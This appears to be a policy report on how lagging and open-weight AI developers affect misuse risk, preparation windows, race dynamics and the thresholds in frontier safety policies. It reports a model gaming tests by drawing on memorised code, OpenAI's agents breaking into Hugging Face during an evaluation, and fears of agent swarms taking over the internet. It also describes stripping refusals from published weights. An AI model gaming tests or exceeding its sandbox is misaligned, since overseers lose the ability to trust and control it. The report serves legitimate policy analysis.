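In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a strategy based on this interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a pathogen, and that some people would try. But she disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep such models away from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards.

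Toner's main argument starts from the falling cost of matching a fixed level of capability. Because of it, a policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, has to cover more people every year, while a policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few very large training runs. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

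A Knight First Amendment Institute essay on whether AI risks justify extraordinary government action contrasts AI models with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium. A downloaded model is much easier to copy.

Toner therefore wants society to prepare for the capability to spread. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers delay open releases for a while and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities so that preparation starts sooner. With a good forecast, preparation can start before any model has the capability, which would give society more time than the lag between leaders and laggards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for more attention to adaptation, as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

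This argument implies that laggards matter for misuse that needs only a fixed level of capability, because their models eventually give that capability to many more people. It doesn't imply that leaders matter less for loss of control. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument because humanity has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans.

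She also admits that the strategy could fail if several dangers arrive at once, or if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Something close to the second has happened. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. That training more than doubled its scores on tests of building exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. To do the same with the public weights of GLM-5.2, another developer would need skill and computing power, but not a new base model.

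Some of Toner's readers objected that it would be better to slow AI development down, and one worried that the world might be unable to return to restrictions after allowing capabilities to spread. That worry is serious because nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded, even if there turns out to be no adequate defence against what it can do. Toner's view that indefinite restriction would fail anyway is probably right for models that become cheap enough to run at home, but it doesn't help if there is no defence. Slowing down would give everyone more time before the capability exists. It would lengthen the time between the leader and the laggards reaching that capability only if the laggards slowed down too, since a leader that slows down alone loses some of its lead.

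### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

When a closed developer discovers that criminals are using its model, it can ban their accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The developer also can no longer help police detect misuse, though police can still notice purchases and suspicious behaviour. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* therefore goes too far when it argues that capable models on local hardware have already ended the prospect of detecting misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

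Once a model is published, other people can remove its refusals. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. In Anthropic's tests on two sets of harmful requests, the original model refused over 90%, while a modified copy refused 2% to 3% and kept broadly similar scientific ability. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells a competing product, but AISI also says that people with access to a model's weights can often easily undo its refusal training.

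Recalling GLM-5.3 would not work, because anyone with a single surviving copy could distribute it again. Its model card showed about 410,000 downloads in one month, though many of these were probably automated or repeated.

Cheaper models also let attackers make more attempts. AISI estimates that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $1,000 buys 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek got much less far into the network, so its 840 attempts may be worth less than 11 with Opus. But GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 in the early stages, so a criminal whose attack needs only those stages gets nearly twice as many attempts for the same money.

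These differences come from publishing the weights, not from being behind. Meta trails the frontier, but when its model is closed it can still shut down an abuser's account. If a leader published its best model, the window would end on the first day. In practice, the leaders keep their best models closed and several of the nearest laggards publish theirs, so a dangerous capability usually loses its safeguards when one of those laggards reaches it.

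### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a preparation window. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Anthropic therefore announced the model in April 2026 without a general release and gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

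Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was an early user of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with the model. An earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Kumari reports that defenders across Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

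Mozilla thinks this could end the attackers' traditional advantage of needing only one flaw. If a model can find every kind of flaw that a human expert can, defenders can use it to find those flaws cheaply and eventually fix them all. So far, Mozilla has found no kind of flaw that human experts can find and Mythos Preview can't. The argument is plausible for a well-staffed browser team, but it holds only if stronger models stop finding new kinds of flaws and the team removes flaws faster than new code adds them.

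Open-weight models caught up over the summer. The percentages in this table are Z.ai's own results on ExploitBench, which tests how far models get in attacking known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Date in 2026 | Event | ExploitBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Not in Z.ai's comparison |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 | 24% |
| July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 | 32% |
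| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | 54% |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 54% |

CAISI also measured 32% for Kimi K3, which makes Z.ai's figures more believable. Claude Fable 5 scored 78% in Z.ai's comparison, so the frontier was still well ahead.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, counting only complete exploits. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. So on this test, an open-weight model had caught up within about 143 days of Mythos Preview's announcement.

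Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. If Epoch AI's cyber lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model had not reached Mythos Preview's overall level.

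Irregular also found a reason to distrust tests that plant flaws in well-known open-source code. GLM-5.3's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the correct version can notice what has changed without being good at finding new flaws. But Irregular has seen closed models do this too, and memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's ability, because Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser.

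Delaying the release of the weights by two weeks lengthened the window from about 129 days to 143. Axios reports that when Z.ai announced the delay, it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", although Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. Outsiders can't plan precisely for the end of the window if even the developer is surprised by how good its model is.

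Some people doubt that there was much of a special danger to prepare for. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Mythos Preview, matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. This weakens the claim that Anthropic alone held a dangerous capability, but the case for a window to prepare remains, because OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5 and ban its users.

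### Why a month is worth more in some fields

Finding a flaw protects users only after the people who run the software install the fix. The programmer jyn, who wrote about the shrinking window after the release of a smaller version of GLM-5.3, thinks that frontier models can now find and fix flaws quickly enough and that deploying the fixes is the hard part. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI got from GLM-5.3 depended on the delay before fixes reach users.

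An invented example shows how much the speed of installation matters. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw and the software's maker ships a fix three months later. Each month, half of the browser users who still lack the fix install it, while hospitals take a year to make the same progress.

| An open-weight model can exploit the flaw after | Browser users still exposed | Hospitals still exposed |
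| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 50% | 94% |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 84% |

Two more months of lag protect three quarters of the browser users who would otherwise be exposed, but hardly any of the hospitals. Money to update old equipment would help hospitals more than another month or two of lag.

Biological defences take even longer to prepare. Toner's suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. A government could buy masks within months, but new drugs and factories take much longer. The first authorised vaccines against COVID-19 arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast but still longer than a preparation window of four to seven months. Vaccine developers also have to know which pathogen to target, and they can't infer an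 attacker's choice from a model's ability to help design one.

The same lag gives less protection in biology than in cybersecurity. The best way to gain time is to prepare before a model can do the harm. Toner wrote in 2025 that there was already enough warning about models that help novices make known pathogens. Anyone who started preparing then has had more than a year, which is longer than any measured lag between leaders and open-weight developers. The time only helps those who used it, and the DNA providers that filled an order for part of the 1918 flu virus show that much simple work was left undone.

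### Harms that need no frontier model

Laggards have been able to cause some harms for years. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X after reports that people were using Grok to undress others in photographs and to make sexualised images of children. An app called DeepNude had produced fake nude pictures of women in 2019, so this didn't require AI close to the most capable of 2026. Grok made it easy to do within a social network, where users could immediately show the results to a large audience.

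SpaceXAI's distance from the frontier was therefore no protection. X could at least restrict the feature on its own service, and did so within days of the investigation. The developer of a downloadable image editor couldn't have restricted copies already on people's computers.

### Open models on the defenders' side

Open-weight models also help people defend themselves, sometimes with tasks that closed models refuse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff investigated the July break-in. They wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

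Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped work out the order of events, identify the stolen passwords and keys, and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Running it locally also kept those credentials and the attackers' data inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

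This is good evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders, since it comes from the victim of a real attack. Hugging Face added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. A leader could solve part of the problem by verifying incident responders in advance and giving them fewer restrictions. That wouldn't help a company that refuses to send confidential data to anyone, and customer checks can exclude small organisations that no leader has heard of. One of Toner's readers called adaptation buffers unjust. The reader may not have meant this, but defenders outside Project Glasswing faced the same future attacks without Mythos Preview.

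Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry would recommend Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for work close to the level of frontier models, and that a consultant at GuidePoint Security had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could make it help with hacking. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. In the same week in August, researchers at the firm Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

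These examples don't show which side gains more. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. He may be right about organisations like his own, which have expert staff and plenty of hardware. But a free model does little to defend a small hospital that has neither, and the hospital may be the first to suffer when criminals get the same model.

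Keeping a model closed does not prevent its misuse either. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria mostly use closed AI to plan attacks. A frontier developer's system also caused the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI (2026) has traced to an evaluation of its own models, and a laggard's model helped with the cleanup.

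## How close laggards affect what leaders do

A laggard can raise the risk even if its own models never harm anyone. If it is close enough to overtake a leader, the leader may test less and release sooner to stay ahead.

### A race in which only the winner's care counts

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this pressure. In the model, several teams race to build the first advanced AI, which is so powerful that only the winner's system matters. Each team draws a capability c at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

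The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome because the losers never finish an AI. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6, the difference between the two. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.9. The chance of disaster is then 70%, but it would have been only 10% if the more capable team had won.

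Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If µ is close to zero, skimping decides the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

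Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has added risk for nothing, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

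s = µ/(en),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Doubling the number of teams or their enmity therefore halves the safety level, unless the teams have some room to spare.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the winner can be. Suppose the winner leads by Δ in capability and has safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, and could then expect to gain at most s − Δ. If it lets the other team win, it can expect s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the winner sets its safety at Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance, although the runner-up builds nothing in either case.

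A third team further back doesn't affect the winner's choice. Extra teams raise the risk only because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two, which averages µ/(n + 1).

Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where each team knows only its own capability. Teams then take large risks if they are weak and small ones if they are strong. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates for real firms.

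| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information increases the danger in this model because a team that knows it is barely ahead has to take more risks to keep its lead. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is still safest. If real firms behaved this way, public benchmarks would be slightly dangerous, because each developer could see how close the next one is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to build trust and reach agreements.

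Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### What the race model leaves out

The runner-up in this model gives up once it sees that overtaking isn't worth the risk. The later model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggests this is too simple, because a capable and very hostile laggard may use an unsafe technology while it is still behind. In that case, the leader can use its lead to be more careful and still not prevent a disaster caused by someone else.

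Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety only slows a team down. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how safety could help a firm compete in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. Close rivals could then push each other to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

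This seems plausible for practices that recruits or customers can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other firms about how much it matters. He also thinks even the best current practice is badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that the effect is strongest for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

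### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Many developers publish rules for what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve such policies. Nine set conditions for stopping a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping a commitment to make its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did. It did so because it believes that, if a careful developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

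Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes one commitment to delay depend on the firm's lead over competitors. The commitment applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Roughly, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is doing enough research to double the speed of progress.

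The clause covers any competitor, so in principle a laggard can release Anthropic from its commitment, but only if it is close to the same capability. If "soon" means within six months, for example, a laggard seven months away doesn't count.

Another commitment applies when every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can. Neither commitment applies if even one leader or near-leader is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in cases its commitments don't cover. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, though this is weaker than a promise to pause.

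Anthropic had reasons besides its rivals to rewrite the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, points out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since doing so could trigger expensive precautions or a pause.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The term "frontier developer" seems to exclude a distant laggard, but it could reasonably include a firm a few months behind.

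Google DeepMind's 2025 framework treats some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless all relevant organisations adopt them. Google's own adoption may depend on whether the others follow. An organisation counts as relevant once it reaches a dangerous capability, even if others reached it earlier, so a laggard could become relevant months after Google does.

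A firm's definition of danger can also make its policy depend on rivals. According to METR's compilation, Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If another developer's model already enables the attack, Meta's arguably doesn't do so uniquely. A laggard that releases open-weight models could then raise the level at which Meta has to act.

The three frontier firms avoid this for some biological and chemical dangers by comparing their models with a fixed past baseline. OpenAI compares the help its model gives novices with the help available from the tools of 2021. Google compares expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. A laggard's release can't change any of these baselines, though it may change what a firm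 does once its model has crossed the threshold.

| Developer | What can loosen its commitment | Which rivals can trigger this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A competitor has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Any developer that is close enough |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Frontier developers |
| Google DeepMind | Other relevant organisations don't adopt similar protections | Any developer that reaches the dangerous capability |
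| Meta | An attack is already possible with somebody else's model | Arguably any developer, however far behind |

### How long a lead allows a pause

Suppose a laggard needs L months at its normal speed to reach the leader's current level, which is the forward-looking gap. If the leader stops, it has about L months before the laggard draws level. But some of the laggard's progress may depend on the leader's. If that share is s, the laggard slows to 1 − s of its normal speed when the leader stops, and the limit becomes

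L/(1 − s) months.

| Share of the laggard's progress that depends on the leader (s) | Longest pause with a 4-month lead | Longest pause with a 7-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4 months | 7 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 9.3 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 14 months |
| 75% | 16 months | 28 months |

The shares are illustrations. The leads fall within the published range, although most published figures are backward-looking.

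A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it continues at half speed, and the laggard loses half of the help it used to get, then with a four-month lead and s = 0.5 the laggard catches up after 16 months, instead of the eight it would take if the leader stopped. The leader does eight months of work in those 16 months, so it has delayed its work by eight months, the same as with a complete stop. In this simple model, the total delay is L/(1 − s) at any reduced speed.

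That delay uses up the whole lead. A leader that wants to keep half of its lead can delay only half as long. It can delay without losing any of its lead only if the laggard slows down by the same amount.

The formula is too generous if the leader stops training but keeps selling its best model. The laggard can learn from that model until it catches up, so s may be close to zero during the pause. The laggard would lose the leader's help mainly after that, when it would have no better model to learn from.

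The type of help matters too. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people who want to slow AI down should ask what the gap would be if American firms slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into those based on domestic talent, data and computing, and those derived from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models for research. Distillation from newly released models should count towards s, but smuggled chips shouldn't, because they keep working during an American pause. tilmanr and Schaeffer emphasize distillation because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to reduce.

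ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. The longer lag would allow a pause of about a year. The formula gives a similar figure for a lead of 6.5 months and s = 0.5, but this doesn't confirm the formula, because ChinaTalk estimated the lag without American help, not a share of progress.

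ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save energy. It looks at two ways in which the leader might slow down:

- American laboratories could limit their compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to cost them part of their lead, but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times more compute, so giving up compute costs less ground than people might expect. If efficiency improves tenfold and everyone's compute grows fivefold a year, a leader that gave up half its compute would fall back by only about two months.
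- They could keep building at the same speed but hold each model back for longer. If the delay is six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the true gap may stay the same or even widen.

Holding models back gives testers and defenders more time before the public gets a capability, but it does little against accidents inside the laboratory.

### Amodei's extra year or two

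In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought that "an extra year or two" to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

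His plan has three steps, though he doesn't insist on their order. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

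A four-month lead is too short for a leader to gain a year or two without an agreement with the laggards. To gain one year, the leader would need s to be about 67%, and to gain two, about 83%. With a seven-month lead, the figures are 42% and 71%. Even then, the leader would use up its whole lead, whereas Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice America's lead.

He proposes slowing the laggards by other means. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Russian state outlet's copy of a report from China's Global Times, says he thinks these measures, if carried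 out well, would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

The proposal is consistent if the measures work. A laggard progressing at a third of its normal speed would take a year to make up four months, and at a sixth it would take two years. But the laggard would have to be slowed before the leader's pause used up its lead, and chip controls work slowly because existing chips keep running. NDTV also notes that Washington has been reluctant to punish Chinese firms for distillation, and that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths.

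Rivals at the frontier quickly agreed with Amodei. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, but that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

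In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules for pacing frontier development. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's reply to worries about China in three points, all of which he agrees with: there are other ways to restrain China, the danger of losing ground has to be weighed against the danger of unsafe AI, and America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

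### Are laggards a constraint or an excuse?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump's instinct is right. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the same case. He put America six to nine months ahead and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

A lead of six to nine months is short enough that if leaders stopped for a year and laggards kept going at full speed, the laggards would overtake them. Some of those laggards publish their models' weights and have weak safeguards, so the most dangerous system could end up with a less careful developer. There is some reason to worry about that if the evidence on the leaders' and laggards' precautions is right.

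But 80,000 Hours replies that China couldn't keep up at this speed without American help. It says the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much China depends on American help and how well the United States can restrict chips. Observing what happens to laggards when leaders hold models back could settle part of it.

Others question whether falling behind would be so terrible. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would suddenly matter so little. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes that the contest will be decided within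 about two years. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's later paper moved the important date to 2028. If the deadline keeps moving, it is a poor reason to refuse a pause of a few months.

The race model helps explain how both sides could be partly right. When capabilities are public and enmity is equal, only the runner-up affects how careful the leader is, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are each other's nearest rivals. Suppose the top firm leads the next frontier firm by 0.05 and the best laggard by 0.5, and enmity is 1. The top firm's safety level can then be only 0.05, and the laggard makes no difference. If the frontier firms agreed to act as one, the laggard would become the runner-up, and the safety level could rise to 0.5. In this example, the laggard limits how much an agreement among leaders can achieve but doesn't give them a reason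 to avoid one.

A more hostile laggard could matter from further behind. Armstrong and colleagues assume equal enmity, but their argument extends to unequal enmity, in which case the leader's safety level is the lowest ratio of gap to enmity (Δ/e) among its rivals. A fellow American firm with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2 would allow a safety level of 0.5. A laggard with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 would allow only 0.3, although it is three times as far behind, because a developer that would hate losing more would take more risk to win.

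This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because chip controls widen the gap but may also increase enmity. If they double both, the leader can be no more careful than before. Sputnik reports that the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's remarks "hostile" and saw a contradiction between asking China to cooperate and trying to hold it back. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. That might work, but it is unlikely to reduce enmity.

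### Which rivals firms name

If laggards were the main reason leaders hurry, leaders should mention them when explaining why they are going faster. Few such explanations are public, and most come from Anthropic.

When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it referred to "competitors" and "other frontier AI developers" in general. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* named OpenAI, Google, xAI and smaller Chinese developers as Anthropic's competitors, but the list was the newspaper's own. The policy's warning about developers with the weakest protections could apply to laggards, leaders or both.

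Anthropic names China much more readily when it asks the government for something. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company urged tighter export controls in July because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. These arguments might be sincere, but the policies would also protect Anthropic's business from cheaper competitors. The robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that Amodei's proposals mix AI safety with national security and commercial interests.

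Anthropic's most recent decision is a better test than its arguments. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Moonshot was then about three months behind on public scores, and OpenAI and Google were closer still. Having close rivals therefore didn't make every delay impossible, at least for a firm with a strong product already on sale. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests that investors didn't expect the pause to cost it much. But pausing releases sets a firm back less than pausing research would, because the firm can continue its research while keeping new models away from rivals who might copy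 them.

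## Which developers a commitment or law needs to cover

A commitment has to bind every developer that could defeat its purpose from outside. Who that is depends on what the commitment is for.

If the leaders agree to pause for a year, a laggard defeats the agreement if it catches up within that year. This happens when its lag is shorter than 12 × (1 − s) months, where s is again the share of its progress that depends on the leaders. With s at 50%, every developer less than six months behind has to join, which means Meta, Moonshot and Amazon, though Amazon is only just inside the limit. With s at 25%, the limit is nine months, so Z.ai and probably several others have to join too. A three-month pause with s at 50% only has to include developers less than six weeks behind, so the three leaders could manage it alone.

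A rule about safeguards against misuse needs to cover more developers. Suppose defences halve the danger of a new capability every six months, and people accept a tenth of the original danger. The danger takes about 20 months to fall to that level (6 × log₂ 10), so every developer that reaches the capability within 20 months of the leader needs safeguards. No published lag is that long. Even if defences halve the danger every three months, the limit is about ten months, which still covers nearly all the laggards.

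### Four cut-offs

A law can't easily cover "anyone less than nine months behind", because people measure the months so differently. Governments use other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | What it measures | When it applies | Whom it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Arithmetic used in training | Before or during training | Efficient followers, and people who modify published weights |
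| Revenue | Size of the business | The year after the money comes in | Small firms with strong models |
| Measured capability | Scores on tests | After training, ideally before release | Models that score too low, by weakness or by design |
| Named list | Who agreed to sign | From the signing | Newcomers and firms that refuse |

### Training compute

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to qualify. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above it.

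California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure from 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois's SB 315 does so from 2028, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would also use this figure.

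These thresholds can miss capable models such as DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's, yet R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within months. If Epoch AI's speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 is right, the EU's presumption would have covered o1 but not R1, and California's threshold would have covered neither.

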